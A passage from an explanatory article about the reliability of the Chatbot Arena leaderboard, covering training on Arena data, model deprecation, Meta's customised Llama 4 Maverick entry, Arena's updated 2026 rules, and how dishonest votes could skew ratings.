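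To estimate the value of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena conversations in the training mix. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with an AI model as the judge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
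| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain on Arena-Hard is equivalent to about 200 rating points against this opponent, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objected that the test used no human votes. The experiment can't show how many points a company would gain on the real leaderboard, but it shows that a model can get much better at Arena's kind of prompt without improving in general knowledge. Comparing a model's Arena rating with its results on private prompts of a different kind would help detect such narrow gains.

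"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of those with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source ones. Prompts change over time, so a model's rating can go out of date when it receives few new votes. A list of each model's retirement date and number of recent votes would show readers which ratings are out of date.

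### Llama 4 Maverick and Arena's current rules

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The rated version was not the one Meta had released to the public.

Arena said in a statement, which Willison reposted, that Meta should have made clear that the rated version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, promised to add the public version and announced stricter rules. Voters may really have preferred the customised model's answers, but readers took its rating for that of a different model.

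Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on April 30, 2026, only publicly available models can appear on the leaderboard, except for early releases on Arena itself. The developer of an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the public version.

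Companies may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous names, as far as Arena's capacity allows. They receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant at any time. If a variant is later released, its score is at first labelled "preliminary". Testing of a public model, however, can't be stopped once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

The new rule for preliminary scores is broader than the one Arena proposed in 2025, which would have applied only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It is also vaguer, since the proposal required 2,000 fresh votes and the policy gives no number. The "preliminary" label addresses the part of a selected score that is due to luck. But the policy doesn't adopt two of the main recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which were to publish the scores of all private variants and to set a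 public limit on how many can be tested at a time, for example three.

Arena now requires every comparison to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons to be between two public models. Public models usually have equal chances of being shown, but Arena may favour new and leading ones. It publishes a list of all retired models. Arena says its weighting of votes keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. The weights can correct for how often each pair appears, but they can't show how a retired model would do on today's prompts, and they don't make a cycle of preferences fit on a single scale.

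A public model's name may not identify exactly what people judged. In August 2026, Arena changed the scores of two Cosmos3 image generators to reflect the developer's own service instead of another company's. It had earlier listed copies of the image generator Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them. A ranking should therefore record each entry's version, settings, hosting service and vote dates, so that readers can check whether the model they plan to use is the one people rated.

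### Dishonest votes

A voter who recognises a model's answers can support it regardless of quality, even when the models' names are hidden. If 2% of the votes in an otherwise even contest always go to the same model, its win rate rises to 51% and its rating by about 7 points. If the share of such votes stays the same, collecting more votes only narrows the uncertainty interval around the wrong rating.

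Possible signs of such votes include users who support one company's models far more consistently than other voters do, and a sudden change in a model's results when neither the model nor the prompts have changed. Neither pattern proves dishonesty, since some people have strong and unusual tastes. An operator can report how many votes its filters removed and publish the ratings with and without those votes. Another check is to compare the ranking with one from a recruited panel whose members can't choose when to vote or which models they see, as long as both groups judge the same outputs.
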